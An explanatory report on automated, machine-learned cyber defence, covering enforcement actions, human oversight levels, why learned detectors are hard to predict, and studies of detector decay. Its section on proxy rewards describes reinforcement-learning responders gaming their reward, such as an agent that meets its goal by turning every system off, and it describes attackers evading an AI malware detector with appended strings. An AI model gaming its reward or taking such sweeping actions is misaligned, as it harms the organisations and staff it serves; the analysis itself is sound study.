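# Machine learning in cyber defence: why it is less predictable, and what that means for delegating enforcement

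## What automated cyber defence does, and what is delegated

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to detect attacks on computers and networks and to act against them with little or no human help. Its oldest forms follow rules written by people, such as locking an account after ten wrong passwords or dropping all traffic from a listed address. Newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour is fitted to data or found by a program through trial and error. Many of these components only alert a human analyst. Some now trigger enforcement actions, which are defensive steps that restrict someone or something, such as blocking traffic, suspending an account or disconnecting a machine from the network. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for systems that respond in this way, excluding those that only detect attacks.

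Automatic response is useful because it is fast. An intruder who controls one machine may need only minutes to steal passwords or start encrypting files, and few security teams can examine every alert that quickly. But an automated system's wrong decisions take effect just as quickly, and nobody can predict how a learned component will behave by reading a set of rules. How much to delegate therefore depends partly on how well people can foresee what the system will do.

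### From sensor record to recovery

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) sets out the US standards agency's account of the usual sequence: detecting an attack, responding to it and recovering from it. The response includes containment, which stops the attack from spreading, and eradication, which removes the intruder's files, accounts and ways back in. Automated defence works from records of events, such as logins and software updates, which sensors produce in far greater numbers than people could read.

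Microsoft has published a timeline of one intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company that uses its Defender security software. A user opened a malicious file, which launched a legitimate Windows program that attackers often abuse to fetch and run code. The second stage of the attack began at 09:23:20, and within the same second two detection engines raised alerts, one about suspicious commands and the other about the overall pattern of activity. Over the next 102 seconds, Defender combined the alerts, checked for signs that the intruder had moved to other machines, and selected device isolation as the response. The isolation command started at 09:25:16. Twelve seconds later, the machine could exchange traffic only with Defender's management service.

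The system took 128 seconds to go from detection to isolation, and QNET's staff did nothing during that time. An analyst then took over the machine, which was already offline, to find the root cause and make the repairs. This is a vendor's showcase, so it is weak evidence of how often things go this well. Microsoft's own timeline also shows that malicious code was running before the isolation, which limited the intrusion but did not prevent it.

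A learned component could replace a written rule at almost any point in this sequence. It could filter the sensor records, label an event as malicious, group related alerts into one incident, choose the response, or pick which files to restore. Ordinary code usually still carries out the final step, such as disabling an account or changing a firewall setting. A product with "AI-driven response" may therefore combine a learned detector with a fixed response rule, in which case the uncertainty is in the detection.

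### Enforcement actions and the cost of a mistake

Five kinds of action cover most of what these systems do.

| Action | What it does | What it costs when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses traffic to or from an address, or stops a program from running | Customers or partners lose a service; one shared address may serve many innocent users |
| Quarantine | Moves a file or message to a place where it cannot run | A document goes missing, or an application fails because it needed the file |
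| Suspend | Disables an account | One employee cannot work; if the account belongs to an administrator, the organisation may lose the person who could fix the error |
| Isolate | Cuts a machine off from the network, usually except for security traffic | The user goes offline; with a server, so does everything that depends on it |
| Restore | Returns files or settings to an earlier state | Legitimate work done since then disappears; an infected backup may bring the intruder back |

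How disruptive a defensive action is depends at least as much on the target as on the action. Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations, and NIST notes that an organisation's leaders may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service. The disruption also depends on how long the action lasts. NIST suggests deciding whether a containment measure should last for hours, for two weeks or permanently, and Defender's isolation ends automatically after a set time. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can also release a device or re-enable an account after investigating. Reversing an action restores access but doesn't recover lost working time, and some actions, such as wiping a computer, may be impossible to reverse. Some products also automate part of the recovery. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* describes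 a "self healing" feature that tries to undo an attacker's changes.

Delaying a block also carries risk. NIST describes organisations that divert an attacker into a sandbox, a closed environment where they can watch what the attacker does, and warns that the delay may let the attacker gain further access. Any setting of an automatic defence is a compromise between missing attacks and harming innocent users.

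Vendors and researchers measure false alarms in different ways. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that a detector marks as malicious, while precision is the share of its alarms that are genuine. Because attacks are rare among ordinary events, a detector can have poor precision even with a very low false positive rate. Microsoft claims at least 99 per cent confidence for containment actions and defines this confidence as detector precision, which would still mean up to one mistaken containment in every hundred.

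### Detectors, responders and how they learn

A detector classifies an event, file or user as malicious or not. A responder selects the action to take after a detection. One product may contain several of each.

Engineers build most learned detectors with supervised learning. They collect past examples, say a million files, each correctly labelled "malicious" or "harmless". An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match most of the labels. In a neural network, one common type of model, these numbers, called parameters, set the strength of the connections between many simple units of arithmetic. The finished detector gives each new file a score and flags the file as malicious if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also disturbs more innocent people. Other detectors learn only what normal activity looks like and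 flag whatever departs from it.

People more often write responders by hand, as playbooks that specify which action to take for a given alert. Responders can instead be trained by reinforcement learning, which Andrew Lohn and colleagues (2023) describe as training with numbers for rewards, in a study by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London. A program observes its surroundings and takes an action, a reward function scores the result, and a second program uses the scores to adjust the first program's behaviour over many trials. For cyber defence, the trials take place in a simulated network, which researchers call a gym. Training produces a policy, the rule the responder uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

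Designers write the reward, and the behaviour that follows from it may not be what they intended. CSET gives the example of an agent with the goal of keeping malware off all systems, which might meet that goal by turning every system off. Such a policy is attractive because it can plan. Vyas and colleagues contrast single-step responses, which are chosen only for their next outcome, with sequential ones, which are chosen also for what they will make possible later.

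A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as one that searches logs and one that disables accounts. The model is trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Software around the model gives it an alert, runs the tool named in its output, adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The agent can work without having been trained on the network it defends, or even on the kind of incident it is handling.

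CSET reported in 2023 that nobody had put an autonomous cyber defence system into operation, meaning agents that devise their own courses of action across a whole network. Commercial products now do something narrower, choosing from a short list of containment steps. Microsoft lists neural networks, decision trees, models of the links between entities, and small language models among the components of its system, but does not say which of them, if any, selects the action.

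### Three arrangements of human control

Delegation means letting a system choose and carry out an enforcement action without a human approving that action. Someone who approves a general policy in advance still delegates each action the system takes under it.

Human approval involves no delegation, because a person must confirm each action the system proposes before it happens. CSET observes that an agent which has to wait at every step loses its speed advantage. The loss is smaller in some cases, because large files take time to copy even for a machine, and some attackers deliberately move slowly to escape notice.

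Under human supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Microsoft describes Defender roughly this way, since a security team can undo every automatic action. At QNET, however, the isolation was complete only 26 seconds after the decision to isolate the machine, so staff could hardly have prevented it, though they could reverse it afterwards.

The system acts without approval or supervision when nobody is watching, or when the effect is complete before anyone could react. A company that turns on automatic isolation but has no night shift has, perhaps without realising it, chosen to let the system act this way at night.

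An organisation can use all three levels of autonomy at once. It might let software quarantine files unattended, isolate laptops under supervision, and shut down a server only with approval. CSET suggests setting the level according to the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. It adds that human defenders are also rarely fully free to act without further approval.

### Whose machines the action affects

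Most automated enforcement takes place on the defender's own network. The organisation that benefits also suffers most of the harm from a mistake, and it can inspect and repair its own machines. CSET limits its vision of autonomous cyber defence to this setting.

Enforcement across a national network affects people who never agreed to it, and one wrong entry in a country-wide filter can cut off a legitimate service for everybody. An internet provider acting for one customer is an intermediate case, because the customer has consented in advance. NIST advises organisations to consider authorising their providers to contain some attacks automatically, such as large floods of traffic that make a service unreachable.

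A server abroad that directs an attack may belong to another victim, whose computer the attacker has taken over, and it is subject to another state's law. A defender who acts on it usually cannot check beforehand what else depends on it or restore it afterwards. CSET leaves action on machines abroad out of its vision and notes that agents operating beyond their own network raise further legal issues.

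### Predictability and five ways of lacking it

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) extends the idea to anticipating a system's performance and safety. A working definition for enforcement also has to include consequences, so predictability here means how well the people responsible can say beforehand what a system will do, and with what effects, in the conditions where it will operate.

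Accuracy is different from predictability. A detector that misses every attack hidden in one type of file performs badly but predictably, so its owners can guard that gap by other means. A detector that errs only once in ten thousand cases is accurate, but it is still hard to predict if nobody can describe those cases in advance. Its owners may know how many people it will wrongly lock out this year, but not whether the hospital's duty doctor will be among them.

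There are five separate ways to fall short, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

- Varying output for the same input. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so an agent may isolate a machine on one run and merely open a ticket on the next. Engineers can often reduce or remove this variation.

- Opacity, where people cannot trace how the input led to the output. CSET counted 20,938 parameters in the winning agent of a 2022 competition in simulated network defence, a tiny number by current standards, and yet nobody could foresee the agent's choices by reading them. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates a predictable system, which does what we expect, from an understandable one, which does so for intelligible reasons. An opaque detector can become fairly predictable through long testing, provided that conditions hold still.

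- Sensitivity to small changes in the input. Two nearly identical files may receive opposite verdicts. Written rules have sharp edges too, since the tenth wrong password locks the account and the ninth does not, but anyone who reads the rule knows where the edge lies.

- Change over time. Microsoft continually revises its detectors, so last month's experience may describe a different program. The surroundings also move as staff install new software and attackers adopt new methods. Researchers call a difference between the training conditions and the present ones distribution shift.

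- Manipulation by an opponent. Attackers choose their inputs with the defence in mind, and they need not aim only at slipping past it. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, describes an attacker who imitates an intrusion convincingly enough that the defence shuts out the organisation's own staff. Written rules have the same weakness: anyone can lock a colleague's account by typing ten wrong passwords.

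A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but it can still surprise an operator who does not know the rule, has missed an update or has never seen the input that arrives. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a case that Enriquez saw in the spring of 2025. An employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Defender detected this and within minutes disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that the restrictions were automatic, mistook them for an intruder spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. Further investigation traced the restrictions to Defender. The detection had been correct, and nothing in the article suggests random behaviour. The analysts did not know in advance what Defender would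 do once its threshold was crossed, and a system built entirely from written rules could have surprised them in the same way.

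## Theoretical reasons why learned defenders are hard to predict

The analysts in the case Enriquez described could have found out beforehand what Defender does after a detection. But researchers have given several reasons to expect a learned component to surprise even owners who have tested it well and understand its training. Some of these reasons apply equally to written rules, and all rest on assumptions that a given deployment may not meet.

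### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's sensors record 10 million events a day, and 100 of these belong to attacks. Its detector flags 99 per cent of malicious events and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On a typical day it raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm suspended an account, about 99 per cent of the suspensions would be wrong.

The general formula is

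precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate (the share of all events that are malicious), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When b is tiny, f dominates the result. For 90 per cent of alarms to be right, the detector could raise only 11 false alarms beside its 99 correct ones, which means a false positive rate of about 1.1 in a million. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still be right only about 1 per cent of the time.

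Axelsson (2000) makes this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, staff would receive about 100 false alarms a day, which one person might manage to check, but only about 2 per cent of all alarms would be correct. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention well before that point. His evidence for this came from studies of power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

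The detector's precision is hard to predict because it depends on the base rate, which in turn depends on the attackers. If they launch 10 attacks a day next month instead of 100, the precision of the company's detector drops from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, even though the detector has not changed. An owner who knows both error rates exactly therefore still cannot predict what share of enforcement actions will hit innocent people. For the same reason, a vendor's precision figure, such as Microsoft's 99 per cent, may not hold for a customer who faces fewer attacks than average.

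The arithmetic holds equally for written rules and learned detectors. Axelsson applied it both to signature detectors, which match known patterns of attack, and to anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour. Among the published results he compared, the best signature detector came close to the required false positive rate, as did two detectors that had learned from records of programs' requests to the operating system. The anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high. These measurements are too old to describe current products.

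The calculation assumes that the system judges each event only once and in isolation. Suppose a second, independent check with the same error rates examines only the 10,099 events that the detector flagged. It would confirm 98 of the attacks and about 10 of the harmless events, so roughly 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be right. But independence is hard to achieve, because two detectors trained on similar data will often both flag the same odd but harmless activity, such as an administrator copying a whole database at night. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to signals, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive, but it also leaves a real intruder free for longer.

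### Distribution shift

Engineers usually test a detector on examples held back at random from the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result on this test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source. The contract no longer holds if the source changes, and the test score places no limit on the error rate for network events that were rare or absent in the training data.

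Networks change constantly. *CAShift* (2025), a study of attack detection in cloud logs, describes how normal behaviour drifts away from what a detector learned. A detector may also have learned to rely on something unrelated to attacks. Atif and Ali (2026) give an example in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*. Every internet packet carries a counter that the sending computer sets to a fixed value (commonly 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows) and that drops by one at each step of the route. In one of their two datasets, different machines had generated the harmless and the malicious traffic, so a detector could largely separate the two using the counter alone. Such a detector would pass every test on that network, but its verdicts would be unreliable on any other.

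*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) makes the classic case that machine learning is poorly suited to intrusion detection. Learning algorithms are best at finding things that resemble their examples, as when a shop recommends books similar to those a customer has bought, but defenders most want to find attacks unlike any seen before. Anomaly detectors are meant to find such attacks, but they work only in a closed world, where their examples of normal activity are nearly complete, and real network traffic is too varied for that. Besides, most unusual activity is harmless. Sommer and Paxson add that errors have more serious consequences in this field than in most others where learning has succeeded, and that good labelled data are scarce.

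Sommer and Paxson's argument applies most strongly to anomaly detectors with a wide remit. It applies less to a detector that sorts files into malicious and harmless after training on millions of examples of both, and such products have become common. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), another CSET study, found that organisations appeared to use machine learning mainly for fairly narrow tasks in support of human defenders, which fits Sommer and Paxson's argument reasonably well.

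Engineers can also retrain a detector or reset its threshold, which sometimes has a good chance of working. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), some detectors still ranked later attacks as more suspicious than most harmless traffic, even though their old thresholds now caught only 8 per cent of those attacks. The same study's detectors caught none of the attacks from families missing from their training data. Retraining also makes a detector less predictable, because each update produces a component that the earlier tests did not cover. If the detector updates itself from live traffic, an intruder can also act slowly and steadily until the detector counts the intrusion as normal, a danger Axelsson already noted.

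Written rules also become less effective as new attacks appear. In an evaluation for the US military research agency DARPA that Axelsson reviewed, signature detectors caught far fewer attacks when these were new. But an engineer can read a signature and see which attacks it covers, and so has some idea of what it will miss.

### Underspecification

Two detectors with the same test score can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-back data. Arbitrary details then determine which model the process returns. One is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training.

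A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 5 grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10, so no amount of early data can distinguish them. But in the model, about 23 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first disease and about 40 per cent at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues ran such simulations and found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but gave peaks orders of magnitude apart.

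They then trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and the same data, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. Any two classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary images, but on 51 per cent of a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings.

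Distribution shift explains the fall in average accuracy, but not the wider spread among identically trained models. If shift were the only cause, those models would all fail in the same way. A vendor's monthly update could therefore match its predecessor on every benchmark and still lock out different people. In cases the benchmarks leave out, a security team's experience with the old version would be a poor guide to the new one.

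Detectors trained on network traffic show a similar problem. Atif and Ali trained three versions of a detector, each on a different selection of the available measurements. All three scored about 0.997 on the network that supplied the training data, using F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. On a second network they scored 0.05, 0.03 and 0.81. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' definition only loosely, because the versions received different inputs, but the score on the first network was just as useless for choosing between them. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues examined nine published models for network tasks such as detecting attacks and classifying traffic. All nine had near-perfect scores, and the reviewers found underspecification in every one, which they traced to problems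 with the training data. Their article is an editorial without peer review, and they chose the papers informally, so the result shows that the problem is easy to find but not how common it is.

Engineers can reduce underspecification by testing for more than average accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each property the application needs, and their results suggest that a model can have these properties without losing ordinary accuracy. But it is hard to know which properties to test. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built a tool called Trustee, which approximates a detector with a small decision tree that an expert can inspect for suspicious shortcuts. They warn that although finding a shortcut proves that the detector is underspecified, a detector may still be underspecified when the expert finds none.

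Two engineers could write different sets of rules that pass the same acceptance tests. Unlike with learned models, though, a colleague can compare the two sets line by line and see where they differ.

### Proxy rewards

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the reward is only a proxy for what the operator wants.

Suppose a designer makes the responder lose one point for each machine it isolates and a larger number of points for each intruder it leaves connected. As in the earlier example, about 1 per cent of the alarms are genuine, and the responder cannot tell which. If the penalty for a missed intruder is 90 points, the responder loses about 0.9 points on average when it ignores an alarm and 1 point when it isolates the machine, so the best policy is to ignore every alarm. If the penalty is 110 points, which the designer may have considered much the same as 90, the responder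 loses about 1.1 points on average when it ignores an alarm, so the best policy is to isolate a machine on each of the day's 10,000 or so alarms.

The reward in this example also doesn't distinguish a spare laptop from the payroll server on payday, so the responder will treat them alike. CSET's agent that turns off every system is an extreme case of the same omission. Real reward functions are often not much more detailed than this one, and the CAGE contests in simulated network defence score responders with similar fixed penalties.

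Detectors rely on proxies too, because training rewards them for matching labels, not for recognising what makes a file dangerous. Hoffman describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber found that an antivirus product from Cylance strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files, which was an efficient way to label ordinary files correctly. When the researchers attached such sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 per cent of them as benign. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said that it had fixed the flaw soon afterwards.

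The argument assumes that the reward omits something important and that training is powerful enough to exploit the omission. Designers can work on both problems by adding terms to the reward, forbidding certain actions, or watching the trained policy in simulation and revising the reward when it misbehaves. A written playbook also captures its author's wishes imperfectly, and a reward at least forces the designer to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. But a playbook's author chooses the actions and so can usually imagine the results, whereas in reinforcement learning the designer chooses only the score, and an automatic search tries actions the designer may never have considered. Knowing the reward isn't enough to predict the policy either, because training often stops before finding the best one. A half-trained responder might isolate some machines and ignore others for no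 reason that anyone could work out from the penalties.

### The limits of testing

An owner needs a very large number of trials to show that a component rarely fails. If a component fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if a component passes all n trials, its owner can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a component fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

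The company in the example can quickly collect enough events to test for false alarms, since it records 3 million in about seven hours. Someone must still establish that those events were harmless, and thousands of them may come from one backup job, so they are far from independent. Attacks are much scarcer, and at 100 malicious events a day the company would need about 82 years to collect 3 million. It could show within days that its detector misses fewer than one attack in a hundred, since that takes about 300 catches in a row, but it couldn't show a miss rate close to one in a million from its own experience.

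The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the component stays the same, so it no longer applies after a distribution shift or any update.

An opponent makes failures even harder to predict, because the failure rate p is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, and attackers choose their inputs. For example, a detector might miss only one malicious file in a million, but all the files it misses might contain a certain string. An attacker who discovers the string can add it to every file, and the detector will miss them all. The 3 million successful trials were sound, but they didn't measure how the detector performs on files chosen to fool it. Skylight's work on Cylance is a real, though less complete, example.

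Even an attacker who knows nothing about the detector can get through by trying repeatedly. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike. If a detector stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.993. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can make all 500. Early failures may alert the defender, who can then shut the attacker out, but attackers can avoid that risk by buying a copy of the product and testing their attacks on it privately.

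Testers can search deliberately for failures, as attackers do. This is a better use of effort than random sampling, but it cannot show how many failures remain. Hoffman suggests that trying to find every flaw may be futile because an attacker has so many possible moves. Mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs without sampling, but only for limited properties.

### When both sides adapt

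The attacks described so far target a fixed defence, but in practice both sides change. Suppose a network has two entrances and the defender can watch only one at a time. The attacker uses the unwatched entrance, the defender moves to watch it, the attacker switches to the other, and the cycle never ends. Each side follows a simple rule, so anyone who knew both rules and the starting point could predict every move. When both sides learn, each side's next move depends on data it has gathered from the other, and the operator knows neither the attacker's data nor how the attacker learns. A test against recorded attacks keeps the attacker's behaviour fixed, so it leaves out how the two sides respond to each other, which is what the operator needs to predict.

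Hoffman collects evidence that adaptation tends to move weaknesses more than it removes them. Engineers often strengthen a model by retraining it on inputs that deceived it, but this can leave it open to other deceptions. One research team broke 13 defences that their designers had reported as effective. Responders that learn by playing simulated games against a single opponent tend to do well against that opponent but poorly against a new one. Colbaugh and Glass, whom Hoffman cites, call such systems "robust yet fragile" because they handle familiar threats well while developing hidden ways to fail.

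The other adaptive system can also be a legitimate program. A firewall might block any machine that sends an unusual amount of traffic, while a backup program responds to a failed transfer by trying again more often. Each block then causes more traffic, which leads to a longer block. This could happen even if both programs only followed written rules, and an engineer who tested either one alone would see nothing wrong.

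Hoffman set out to explore a worst case and cautions that it is too early for definite conclusions. Many attackers reuse the same tools against thousands of targets and never adapt to any one of them. An organisation can also let its defence change only when staff have tested and approved a new version. That makes the defence easier to foresee, but the attacker then faces the same defence until the next release.

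### Randomised defence

Game theory shows that unpredictability can also make a defence better. Suppose a defender can inspect one of two servers each night, and an attacker will break into one. The defender loses 3 points for an uncaught break-in on server A and 1 point for one on server B. A defender who always inspects A loses 1 point every night, because the attacker goes to B. If the defender instead chooses afresh each night, inspecting A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, the expected loss is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 points if the attacker chooses A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 points if the attacker chooses B. Randomising therefore reduces the expected loss by a quarter, even if the attacker knows the probabilities.

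The same idea may help with underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified type of neural network and showed that someone who knows one trained network can find a small change to the inputs that triples that network's error. The change hardly affects a second network that has the same ordinary test score and differs only in its random starting values. A defender could therefore train several detectors and pick one at random for each file, so that an attacker would not know which weakness to target. It is doubtful how far this carries over to real products because, as Hoffman notes, an input that deceives one model often deceives others trained for the same task.

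Randomness helps a defence only when an opponent is trying to outguess it, not when events arrive by chance. Axelsson considered a detector that chooses at random between two settings and found that its results only fall between those of the two settings. He used it as a minimum standard for judging other detectors and did not recommend building one.

A defender can be unpredictable to the attacker without being unpredictable to the operator. In the two-server example, the operator knows the exact probabilities, knows that the system will only ever inspect A or B, and can keep a secret record of each night's draw. The attacker lacks only the draw, but without it cannot predict which server will be inspected. The operator can also randomise the inspections while keeping the enforcement actions fixed, so that staff know exactly what will follow any detection. Who gets caught will still vary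 from night to night, which matters little for intruders but rather more for an employee whom the detector wrongly flags.

The owner of an opaque learned detector may be unable to foresee its mistakes, while an attacker with a copy can search for one and then rely on it. This is worse than having a detector that only its owner can predict. Skylight's researchers, for example, could predict how Cylance's product would classify the files they had altered, but Cylance had to learn this from them.

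## Experiments on learned detectors

Researchers have measured many of these problems on real files and traffic. Detectors often get close to perfect scores in published tests, but many of those tests were easier than real use.

### Faults in published tests

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers on using machine learning for tasks such as finding malware or network intrusions, all from the four leading security conferences. They looked for ten faults and found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, which means using data that do not represent what the system would meet in practice. It affected 90 per cent of the papers at least in part. In 73 per cent, training used information that would not be available in real use, such as data from a later period. More than half of the papers tested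 their system only in the laboratory. Although the reviewers chose the papers by hand, all 49 authors who replied, out of 135 contacted, agreed that their paper might have at least one of the faults.

Arp and colleagues then repeated some experiments with a fault removed. In one, they trained malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. Researchers can easily produce this mixture by accident, because about 70 per cent of the clearly malicious apps in the main public archive come from Chinese stores. Drebin, a widely studied detector, caught 96 per cent of the malicious apps. When the malware also came from Google's store, Drebin caught 85 per cent. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent, because most of the apps were harmless and it still classified those correctly. The web address of Google's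 store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

Another experiment used 119 minutes of recorded traffic from three computers and nine smart devices during a simulated malware infection. Kitsune, a detector made of several neural networks, caught 88 per cent of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A simple rule that flagged any ten-second window with an unusual number of packets caught 99.6 per cent at the same false positive rate. The infection was so conspicuous in this recording that a good score on it doesn't show that a complex detector is needed.

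A method can still work after a fault in its data is removed. Two programs that identify programmers by their coding style lost 48 per cent of their accuracy when Arp and colleagues deleted unused template code from the test files. After retraining on files without that code, the programs were only 6 to 7 per cent less accurate than originally.

### Decay over time

The usual method shuffles the files before holding some back for testing, which makes malware look easier to detect than it is. Malicious programs come in families whose members share much of their code. If a family first appeared in June 2015, shuffling will put some of its members in the training data and others in the test, so the detector only has to recognise programs similar to those it was trained on. A detector trained at the end of 2014 would have had no examples of that family.

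Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. In shuffled tests, the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

The share of malware in the test data also affects the score. MaMaDroid's best published score came from data that were 86 per cent malicious, but only about a tenth of Android apps are malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90 per cent in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96, even with the apps in time order. A program that labelled every app malicious would score about 0.95 on that test.

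In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of 259,230 apps to follow Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same inputs, for four years after training. The detectors' shuffled scores were 0.85 and 0.84, but their averages over the 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. Drebin's score stayed near 0.75 for nine months, so its owner would have had no warning that it would sink to 0.31 early in the third year, recover to 0.55 and end at 0.14.

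For enforcement, it matters whether an ageing detector misses more malware or flags more harmless apps. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025, using a collection of just over a million apps. One of the strongest detectors had an F1 score of 0.97 on held-back apps from the training years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on those from 2018 onwards. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2 per cent to 64 per cent, but the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent, perhaps because harmless apps change less.

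About half of the apps in most years of this dataset were malicious. If only a tenth were malicious, the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) would fall over time from about 80 to about 75 per cent, because its correct alarms decrease faster than its false ones. Kan and colleagues also found that Drebin's precision fell, averaging 85 per cent over the first two years and 75 per cent over all four. Training Drebin mostly on malicious apps cut the number of malicious apps it missed over four years from 13,251 to 5,878, but raised the number of harmless apps it flagged from 3,201 to 48,891.

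Detectors for other kinds of file may last longer. In tests by Kan and colleagues, a detector for Windows programs averaged an F1 of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF documents averaged 0.97, though only over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. The Windows test may also have been easier, because it counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it, compared with four for Android. Decay varies even on Android, where the detector from the *LAMDA* study fell only from 0.86 to 0.67 on an older collection of apps and then stayed level.

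These experiments leave a detector unchanged for years, but a vendor would normally update it. Retraining every month on all new apps raised the four-year averages of Drebin and DeepDrebin to 0.79 and 0.82, but it required correct labels for 201,490 apps. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling them all would take almost seven years. Labelling only the 1 per cent of apps that the detector was least sure about raised the averages to 0.63 and 0.65, and would take 25 days.

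### Newer detectors and language models

Some recent detectors use language models to interpret what a program does, in the hope that its behaviour changes more slowly than its surface features. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that compares a file's low-level code with stored examples. Its F1 score fell from 0.968 on files from mid-2023 to 0.951 on files from the second half of 2024, while an older detector's score fell from 0.948 to 0.905. *MARD* (2026) reports that a detector using several language-model agents to judge Android apps gave stable results for up to five years. In the same test, the accuracy of a conventional detector designed to keep learning fell to 71 per cent.

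Both results come from the designers' own tests, and eighteen months is a short trial. A neural network also resisted decay better than Drebin in the two-year test by Pendlebury and colleagues, averaging 0.64 against 0.58. That advantage disappeared over the four years of the later study.

Language models also make time-ordered tests harder to arrange. Malware from 2021 is older than much of the text that current models were trained on, so a model may have been trained on public analyses of the families in the test. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 65 per cent had or probably had some leakage of this general kind. In its own experiment on finding vulnerable code, adding 20 per cent of the test data to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, which is more than *AsmRAG*'s final lead of about 0.05 over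 the older detector. Leakage through general training text may have a weaker effect, because the experiment added the test examples directly to the final stage of training. Still, the 2026 results are at best tentative evidence that language models slow the decay.

A detector built on a rented language model can also change when the supplier updates the model. Evertz and colleagues gave the same hate-speech task to three versions from OpenAI's GPT-4 series, which caught 82, 41 and 62 per cent of the hateful posts. A later version applied a stricter definition of hate and classed some insults as merely toxic. The researchers think better instructions could reduce such differences, but an owner who didn't know about the update would have no reason to rewrite the instructions. In 53 of the 72 papers, the researchers could not tell exactly which model version the experiment had used.

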